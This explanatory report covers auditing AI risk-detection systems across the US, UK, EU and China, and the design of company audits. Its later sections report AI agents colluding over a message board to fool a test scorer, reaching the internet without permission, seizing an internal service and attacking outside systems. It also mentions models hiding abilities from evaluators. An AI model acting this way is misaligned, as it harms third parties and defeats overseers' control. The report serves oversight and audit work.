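# Independent audits of national systems for detecting dangerous AI, and whether they can be checked across borders

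## What is a national AI risk-detection system, and what is an audit of one?

A national AI risk-detection system is the set of people, tests, thresholds and reporting duties a country uses to find out whether an AI model can do something dangerous or already has. It covers severe dangers: real help with a biological weapon, computer network attacks that a model carries out on its own, and escape from human control. Part of the system sits inside the companies that build the models, and the rest sits in government. Some countries have a national testing body, a government organisation that tests AI models itself. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is a small centre in the Commerce Department. The American centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce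 Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. By November 2026, it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

An audit of such a system is an independent examination against stated criteria, with access to evidence that the public does not have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that company accounts and food supply chains get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does, and argues for closing the gap.

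### From access to action

Detection starts with access to the models, which in the United States depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators examine models before and after public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which are the trained refusals and filters that keep a chatbot from answering, say, a question about nerve agents. If a model refuses every request, testers learn that its safeguards worked in that test, but very little about what the model could do for someone who got round them.

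*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is a useful guide to the steps after that. The institute wrote it before taking its present name in February 2025, and its methods may have changed since. It concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough way to identify them. It admitted that this could miss other risky systems.

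Next it chose which risks to test for: help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models acting autonomously in ways that limit human oversight, effects on society such as manipulation, and weak safeguards. It had also begun to map how a capability could lead to harm, because that affects how the test should be designed. For example, if the concern is an inexperienced person with bad intentions, the test questions should be worded the way such a person would write them.

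The tests vary in the resources they need. Automated question sets need the least, and another language model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a task, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute was piloting these tests in tiers. Automated tests took a few days. If they found something worrying, a week or two of manual work followed, and a large jump in capability could lead to several weeks of full red-teaming.

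A score means little on its own, so testers first compare it with baselines, which are the results of human experts, novices or earlier models on the same task. They then compare it with a threshold, the result at which a model counts as dangerous and a stated action must follow. The institute described setting thresholds in advance as a long-term ambition. The timing matters because a company or ministry that has already seen the score can always set the threshold just above it.

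The result then has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. In the United States, government evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that possible actions include making the model decline certain tasks for ordinary users and postponing its release. It is often unclear who can order these actions. CAISI works by voluntary agreement, yet MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy*, describes American authorities using export controls to decide which models reach the public.

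A second route into the system starts from events instead of tests. After release, a company or a user notices that a model has broken into a network or helped someone do serious harm, and tells the authorities, who can then ask whether other models could do the same. Such a channel exists for incidents like the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a swarm of some 700 OpenAI agents. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists that hack among the reasons calls for independent evaluation have grown more urgent. The route works only if somebody has a duty to report to a named recipient by a deadline. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) that no American federal law specifically obliges AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities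 to the government, though some states have passed incident-reporting laws.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use the words "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but they mean different things. An evaluation measures something, such as how well a model helps a novice with a laboratory protocol. Verification establishes whether a specific claim is true. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit, which is broader than either, is defined in their work as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.

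Suppose a company announces that it tested whether its new model could help with biological weapons, and that the model scored below the danger threshold. Running the test again is an evaluation. Checking that the tested model and the released model are the same is verification. An audit would do some of both and also examine who chose the test, how long the testers had, whether earlier runs gave a worse score, and what happened to any staff member who objected.

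Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent MIT Press book that defines an AI audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that attach to a system. That definition does not mention confidential evidence, whereas Brundage and colleagues include deep access to it in theirs. The stricter definition is more useful for a detection system, since most of what an auditor would want to see is secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and lists human-led audits as one of four ways to do it, alongside software, hardware and protection for whistleblowers.

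Auditors also sort checks by who does them. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has a stake in the result, typically as a customer inspecting a supplier. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both. AI companies do a great deal of first-party testing, and they know their own models best, but they also want to launch on time. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) call internal auditing insufficient and warn that current approaches to AI auditing can be actively harmful. NPR found that outside evaluators also face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

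The British institute calls itself a third-party evaluator, which is fair when it evaluates a private developer's model. The label fits less well from another country's point of view. MeriTalk reported that CAISI's tasks include evaluating "adversary AI systems" and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. If CAISI clears an American model, an official in Beijing has reason to treat this as the American side vouching for itself.

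### Two levels of audit

An auditor can therefore examine a company or the government body that checks companies. At a company, the auditor asks whether the firm's own detection system works. This includes whether the firm ran the tests it claims to have run, whether anyone cut them short to meet a launch date, and whether a bad result reached someone who could delay the release. At the government body, the auditor asks which models it received and which ones developers kept back, whether it moved on to deeper tests when its own procedure required them, and whether anyone higher up softened the findings.

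Recent events at the American centre show why an audit would examine the government level. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Critics fear that its findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. With its reports no longer public, outsiders have little evidence to confirm or dismiss the critics' fear.

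In China the auditor would first have to work out whom to audit. The country's self-described counterpart to the Western institutes is a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reported that the network did not appear set up to test frontier models independently. Lee and Hedlin still saw no Chinese equivalent of the American centre in October 2026.

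The levels also depend on each other. If a government body mostly reads test results that companies send it, an audit of that body alone could certify that it reads the results carefully but miss that the results are bad. This could happen in the United States, where the voluntary accord that company executives signed at the White House in September 2026 seems, on Lee and Hedlin's reading, to leave most safety testing to the laboratories.

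### Purpose, scope and rules

Someone must state a system's purpose before an auditor can find fault with it. The AI Security Institute said its purpose was to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are. That is a mission to inform, so an auditor could hardly fault the institute for failing to block a release.

A system's scope is the set of models, developers and risks it examines. CAISI's 2025 instructions directed it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples don't include a model's ability to manipulate people's beliefs, which the British institute listed.

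The rules are the procedures and thresholds. An example is the rule that a worrying result in the automated tests leads to expert testing. An auditor can turn this rule into a checkable claim, which is a statement precise enough that named evidence could show it to be false. One file with a worrying result and no expert test would disprove the claim.

### Why a compliant system can still miss the danger

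Suppose a testing body receives twenty models in a year, four of which are dangerous. It runs automated tests on all twenty, but the tests flag only two of the dangerous ones. The body passes both to its experts and reports them to the minister on time. It has followed its rules in every case and its files are perfect, but its detection rate, the share of dangerous models it catches, is 50 percent.

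The numbers above are invented, but the AI Security Institute has listed this weakness, false negatives in the lower tiers, as an open scientific question. If a quick test misses a problem, evaluators skip the slower test that might have caught it. The institute also said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out close to the most that a well-motivated attacker could get from a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to generalize test results much beyond the specific settings of the test.

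A danger can also fall just outside the scope. China's binding duties depend on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A powerful model that a laboratory uses only internally would seem to be exempt. Non-binding Chinese guidance goes further and mentions models that deceive their evaluators. A model that hides its abilities during testing is about the worst case for an auditor who works from records, because the records will all be in order.

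The auditor therefore needs different evidence to judge compliance and effectiveness. Dates, logs and reports show whether the system followed its procedures, but its effectiveness depends on the dangers it missed, which its files don't record. A system can also be effective without complying, as when a tester ignores the procedure, follows a hunch and finds a danger. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits that decay into a "checkbox exercise", and about an expectations gap, in which the public takes an audit to guarantee more than the auditor agreed to examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built assessment regime could overlook the most consequential risks. A clean compliance audit of such a regime would probably make things worse by making people less vigilant.

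### Why another country would want to know

An AI model built in one country can damage another country. According to MacCarthy, American officials suspect that people in China could use advanced American models against critical infrastructure in the United States, and Chinese leaders have a similar fear about their own networks. Each government therefore has a direct interest in whether the other would notice a dangerous model in time.

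A government currently has to guess, for the most part, whether a rival's detection system works. From outside, a careful system whose work is secret looks the same as an empty one, and a cautious government will plan for the empty one. It then has a reason to speed up its own models, since holding back seems to reward the reckless party, and its rival reasons the same way. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the American position in September 2026: "We don't have trust and we can't verify." AP's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes his remarks. An opinion piece in The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), makes the modest proposal that each side get enough visibility into the other's fears and safety work that suspicion stops serving as an excuse for reckless acceleration. It also notes that the fiercest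 pressure on American companies seems to come from one another, so better information about China would remove only part of the reason to race.

As of late November 2026, no foreign government or international organisation appears to have published an audit of a national AI testing body, though a confidential one may exist. This does not count reviews by a country's own audit office. An international network of the national institutes does exist. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the policy think tank IAPS, recommends that members share best practices for safety evaluations and decide what information to exchange. This is much more limited than giving a foreign auditor access to an institute's files.

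## What do today's national systems do, and what can outsiders see of them?

A foreign auditor would begin with what a country has already made public, and the amount varies a lot. Britain publishes a good deal about its test results but can't make companies cooperate. The European Union has the strongest legal powers, but outsiders can see little of how it uses them. China requires companies to pass checks before they launch a chatbot, but these mostly cover what the chatbot says. The United States has early access to models from five leading developers, and in 2026 it moved an important part of its system into classified work.

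### United States: access by agreement

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI works by voluntary agreement and had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026 because Congress had passed none of the bills that would grant it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in 2024, and a government spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called those partnerships "ongoing". Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

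The agreements provide for tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified environments, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Classified testing presumably matters most when the test itself contains a secret, such as an unpublished flaw in military software.

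Outsiders can learn little from NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations. The announcement doesn't include a list of models, the results, or the number of evaluations that led a developer to change something. The figure could mean 40 models or several rounds of evaluation on a dozen. NIST also doesn't say how often developers supply models with the usual safeguards in place.

The list of developers is more useful. Tom's Hardware described the five as every major American frontier laboratory, but they don't include Meta, which has also signed the White House accord. A foreign government could spot that gap from news reports, but it would find it much harder to detect a small laboratory that nobody had written about, or a model that one of the five had kept to itself.

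### The secret cyber tests

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a second testing route, alongside CAISI's, that covers only cyber capabilities and not help with biological weapons or escape from human control.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency jointly develop a classified set of tests and a threshold. A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get it. The government helps choose these partners, which use their early access to help protect critical infrastructure.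 An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. But the government can stop a release in other ways. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI was only peripherally involved in those decisions, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which attributes the decision on the Anthropic models to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. An auditor could therefore find CAISI's test files in perfect order and still learn very little from them about why the government blocked one model and let another through.

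The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, two days after the deadline, the White House announced that it had finished. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

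Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued for the records, and the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could tell from them that two senior technology officials took part in the discussions, but almost nothing else. An outsider can therefore find out when the White House says it finished the framework, but not whether the threshold is sensible or whether anyone has applied it.

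Agencies have decent reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and a cyber test may contain a real vulnerability. But an agency can describe a test without publishing the questions. CAISI's partnership with the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale kept the questions private but published the subject areas and the results for roughly 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models were typically about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. The NSA could probably publish a similar outline of its cyber tests without helping attackers much.

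Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes a different complaint in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026): the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outsider can catch a mistake. The order does spread the work of building the tests over several agencies, but they all belong to the same administration.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. This would take some extra time and would probably improve the tests. It would do less to reassure the Chinese government, because the centres work under contract to the US Defense Department.

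### How much has CAISI stopped publishing?

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Gizmodo relayed. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, who expected the evaluations themselves to continue.

NIST's list of the centre's publications, as of 24 November, includes several entries from after the June instruction, so the Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research seems overstated. Two of these entries concern GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Another describes a joint exercise with Britain's AISI, and the newest gives guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

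Neither model named in those newer entries is American, although the joint exercise may have involved one. If the pattern holds, the centre still publishes its findings on Chinese models but not on American ones. Chinese officials could learn something about its methods from these reports, but much less about whether it notices when an American model is dangerous, which is what they would most want to know.

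### Who checks the American system?

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role and argued that open findings help researchers and warn businesses about flaws in Chinese models (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Those are good reasons to publish, but they have little to do with checking whether CAISI does its job well. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press.

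The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) explains the president's order to members of Congress. An audit would also have to establish what the agencies did after the order.

An inspector general, the independent watchdog inside a federal department, could do that work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published eight reports between 21 September and 16 November 2026, on subjects such as the census, weather-service staffing and financial statements. None was about CAISI, but one was an audit of how NIST, CAISI's parent body, assessed applicants for semiconductor funding. An older or confidential review of CAISI may exist.

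CAISI is a small organisation that gets $10 million a year, and its leadership is unsettled. In April its new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. NIST's head is now also CAISI's acting director, according to the Associated Press. An auditor would want to know how many people are left to run the tests and whether the departures interrupted any tests.

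### American changes since October

President Trump has put a new group, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of much of this work. It began in October with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That instruction is weaker than a statutory duty to report.

The voluntary White House accord now also has deadlines. On 3 December, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have independent board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance.

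Outsiders can check whether companies meet these dates, at least if the companies announce whom they have hired. The dates leave the role of the government's own testers unclear. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn, speaking to the Associated Press, asked what role government testing has left if companies build their own evaluation systems and also hire outside evaluators.

### Britain: more publication, no compulsion

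AISI sits inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It isn't a regulator, and no statute lets it demand a model or block a release. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, as they do with CAISI. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which makes AISI's roughly $80 million a year.

AISI publishes research, evaluation results and some of its tools. The tools include Inspect, open-source software for running evaluations, so outsiders can examine part of how AISI tests models and run similar tests themselves. The published results vary in how much they reveal. In May 2024, for example, AISI released results for five models under colour names, without saying who had developed them. AISI found that several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and that simple tricks could get past the safeguards on all five.

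Later in 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those reports are much more useful to an auditor, who can connect the results to a product and a release date and compare them with the developer's own account.

Some of the most sensitive test material stays secret, for the same reasons as in America. The lack of public information about which models AISI wanted and didn't get is harder to defend. In its May 2024 report on AI governance, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access for testing before release. It asked the government to list the models tested, summarise the findings and name any developer that had refused access, which is much the same information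 an auditor would seek first.

That report is the most relevant domestic review of AISI, but the committee covered AI policy as a whole and didn't examine the institute's case files. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, also published a report in 2024 on how government departments use AI. It doesn't appear to have published an audit of AISI's ability to detect dangerous models.

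### European Union: strong powers, confidential files

The EU's AI Act addresses severe risks from general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

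These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office does the day-to-day work. The first step is usually a request for documents or information. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that gives a misleading answer. The Commission has issued its first binding requests.

If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or for the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI and AISI don't have comparable powers.

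The 10²⁵-operation threshold determines which models the law presumes to be risky, not which models are dangerous. A voluntary code of practice adds some detail. Developers that sign it define their own risk levels and send the AI Office a report on each model, so an auditor would have to ask whether the Office ever rejects a level that a company has set too high. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, as short as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

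The law and the code are public, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would help a foreign auditor check the system's scope. The evidence behind the list is mostly confidential, because the Act protects trade secrets and other sensitive information that companies hand over. Companies can also leave such material out of the published summaries of their safety work. The duties apply only to models on the EU market, and the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

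In a 2024 report on the Union's AI ambitions, the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, criticised weak coordination and investment. The AI Office had no enforcement record to examine at the time. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, by August 2028.

### China: binding checks on content, guidance on severe dangers

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, China's leaders called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. This comes close to stating the purpose of a national detection system, but it doesn't by itself create a legal duty or specify what a laboratory should test.

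China's binding rules are older and narrower. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing. Outsiders can check whether a particular chatbot is listed, but they can't see its security assessment.

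Some of the rules are precise. A 2024 technical document, which the authorities later developed into a national standard, called for companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It also included a separate set of questions, of which a model had to refuse at least 95 percent. An auditor could check those numbers fairly easily. But most of the 31 risks are about matters such as political content, discrimination and commercial violations, so a model could pass while being very good at breaking into computer networks.

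Guidance covers more of the severe dangers. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, dealt with loss of human control and knowledge that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The current version, 3.0, is also guidance, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring it.

China has been adding to this system. Its national computer emergency response team began a testing initiative in May 2026, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, discussed AI on 29 June. The initiative could matter a great deal to a foreign auditor, because the China AI Safety and Development Association did no testing of its own in 2025. How much it matters will depend on whether the team looks for dangerous capabilities and tests models before release.

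China also has a National Audit Office, but it answers to the State Council, which oversees the ministries involved. It doesn't appear to have published a review of how well the country detects dangerous AI. A confidential review may exist, and a foreign government would have no obvious way to find out.

### The four systems compared

| System | Purpose | Scope | Rules | Publication | Domestic oversight |
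|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Inform the government about national-security risks and help developers improve their models | Five developers with CAISI agreements; a separate process for advanced cyber capabilities | Voluntary access; classified cyber threshold; export controls as a separate power | Some CAISI reports, recently on Chinese models; cyber framework unpublished as of September 2026 | Questions from Congress; no CAISI audit among the inspector general's eight latest reports |
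| **Britain** | Inform the government about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI | Advanced models that developers agree to share | Voluntary access; no power to block a release | Research, tools and selected results; some models unnamed | Parliamentary committee report in 2024; no apparent audit of detection work |
| **European Union** | Enforce duties to assess and reduce systemic risk | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Binding duties, information requests, evaluations and fines; developers that sign the code define their own risk levels | Law, code and a required list of models; company files mostly confidential | Court of Auditors report from before enforcement; Commission review due by August 2028 |
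| **China** | Control public AI services; leaders also want monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Public services that can influence opinion; guidance covers more dangers | Binding assessment and filing; Framework 3.0 is guidance | Rules and lists of filed services; assessments unpublished | National Audit Office under the State Council; no apparent published review |

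## How can a company's detection system be audited?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for the company half of an audit. It proposes that outside auditors examine a whole company, including the models it never releases, and state how much confidence each conclusion deserves.

### What the auditor examines

The proposed audit covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An agent breaking into someone else's network during a test would count as unintended behaviour.

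For each risk, the auditor examines the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance (who makes safety decisions and what they know when they make them). Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of it. If the computing records show a huge job that matches no declared model, the auditor has reason to ask the company about it.

Brundage and colleagues insist that an audit cover the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the overall danger. A company might guard its public chatbot well while running a research prototype on its internal network with the safeguards off. It might also loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves, so Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change.

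The auditor may need interviews and access to versions of the model without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, training and test logs, computing records, past incident reports, and notes from the meetings where staff approved a release. To limit leaks, auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

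The independence rules also come largely from financial auditing. A lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company, and there should be a limit on how much of the audit firm's revenue comes from one client. Other professions have set that limit at 10 or 15 percent, which may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. People should wait before moving between the company and the audit firm, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. A separate oversight body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

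### The four assurance levels

The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor sees and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can support | What it can miss | Readiness and cost, estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal documents and interviews | "Our tests found no sign of this dangerous capability" | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Ready; $300,000 to $600,000 |
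| **2, moderate** | Months; deeper access to key systems, sample logs, computing records, past incidents, staff from several departments | "The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure" | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
| **3, high** | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | "There was no undeclared training run above the agreed size" | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware or monitoring | Perhaps early 2027; several million dollars a year |
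| **4, very high** | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, hardware checks | "The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027; several million dollars a year |

At levels 1 and 2, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption is often reasonable for a customer or an insurer, but a rival government wouldn't make it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that level 4 could be used to verify US–China cooperation. They considered level 4 infeasible when they wrote, and their dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would start soon.

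They also wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and the best current work reached level 1. One of their examples came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, which reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

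### What a company's own auditors can do

A company can also employ auditors itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. The team can stay for years and see material that the company would hesitate to show an outsider. It can check whether the monitoring covers every place where agents run, and whether a warning reaches somebody who can stop them.

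Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to go out of date quickly, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about escalation and decision rights last longer and cost less to produce. Outside testers have mostly not examined these parts of a detection system, so internal audit could add a lot.

But internal auditors still work for the company. Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, and a foreign government would surely agree. They probably help outsiders mainly by leaving good records to check.

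### Auditing one claim

Suppose a company says, "We would notice within a day if our agents attacked an outside system."

The auditor would first have to define the claim's terms. "Attacked" should include logging in with a stolen or leaked password. "Our agents" should include prototypes in training and testing, since these often run with fewer safeguards. "Notice" is the hardest to define, because an alarm can go off without anyone understanding it. In a useful version of the claim, the time to notice runs from the first unauthorised access until someone with the authority to halt the agents knows what the agents have done.

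The auditor would then ask for some documents:

- a list of every environment where agents run, and what monitoring each one has
- the rules that trigger an alert, and the procedure for passing it on
- the record of earlier incidents, with the times of the attack, the first alert and the decision to act.

The auditor then examines the logs, which include outgoing network traffic, agents' transcripts and alert tickets. The auditor compares the runs in the computing records with those the monitoring system covered. If the company ran 10,000 agents and monitored 9,000, it can't make the claim about the other 1,000. The auditor should also sample alerts that staff dismissed and find out what happened afterwards.

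Interviews can explain why staff dismissed an alert. The person on call at 3 a.m. may not feel able to stop an expensive experiment, even if the written procedure allows it. People will only admit this if they feel safe. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, and two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

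Finally, the auditor tests the system. They could set up a decoy server outside the company, have an agent attack it without telling the security team when, and measure how long the team takes to respond. One success would prove little, so the auditor would need to repeat the exercise in different environments. They could also pose as a victim, write to the company's public security address, and see how long the message takes to reach the right person.

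### How the claim fares against the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July and concluded on 20 July that this was probably related to the attack. That was nine days after the compromise began and four days after the disclosure, so the one-day claim would have failed.

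The earlier history is more worrying, because OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the attack:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept using the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary |
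| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline and tightened controls, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

The alarms worked at least twice, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed the warning signs and failed to act on them. An audit that only checked whether alerts fired would have passed this system. Tracing what happened after the 27 June alert might have exposed the problem two weeks before the attack.

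An ordinary model evaluation would probably not have helped, because auditing one model instead of the company risks missing other dangerous models. On 26 June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack. The other, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

OpenAI also says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. An auditor could test this by running those guardrails on the agents' transcripts. If they do flag the attack, the next question is why OpenAI had nothing comparable monitoring its most capable prototype.

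The delay was much longer in another case. An intrusion into an Australian government portal took place on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after learning of it. The one-day claim fails again. Even a company that kept its promise to notice within a day could leave the victim exposed for weeks if it delayed telling them, so a foreign government would also want a promise about how soon it will be told.

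### What METR's investigation could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and could talk to staff.

This was enough to show that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that the attack grew out of that effort. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Probably no one could have established this from outside the company.

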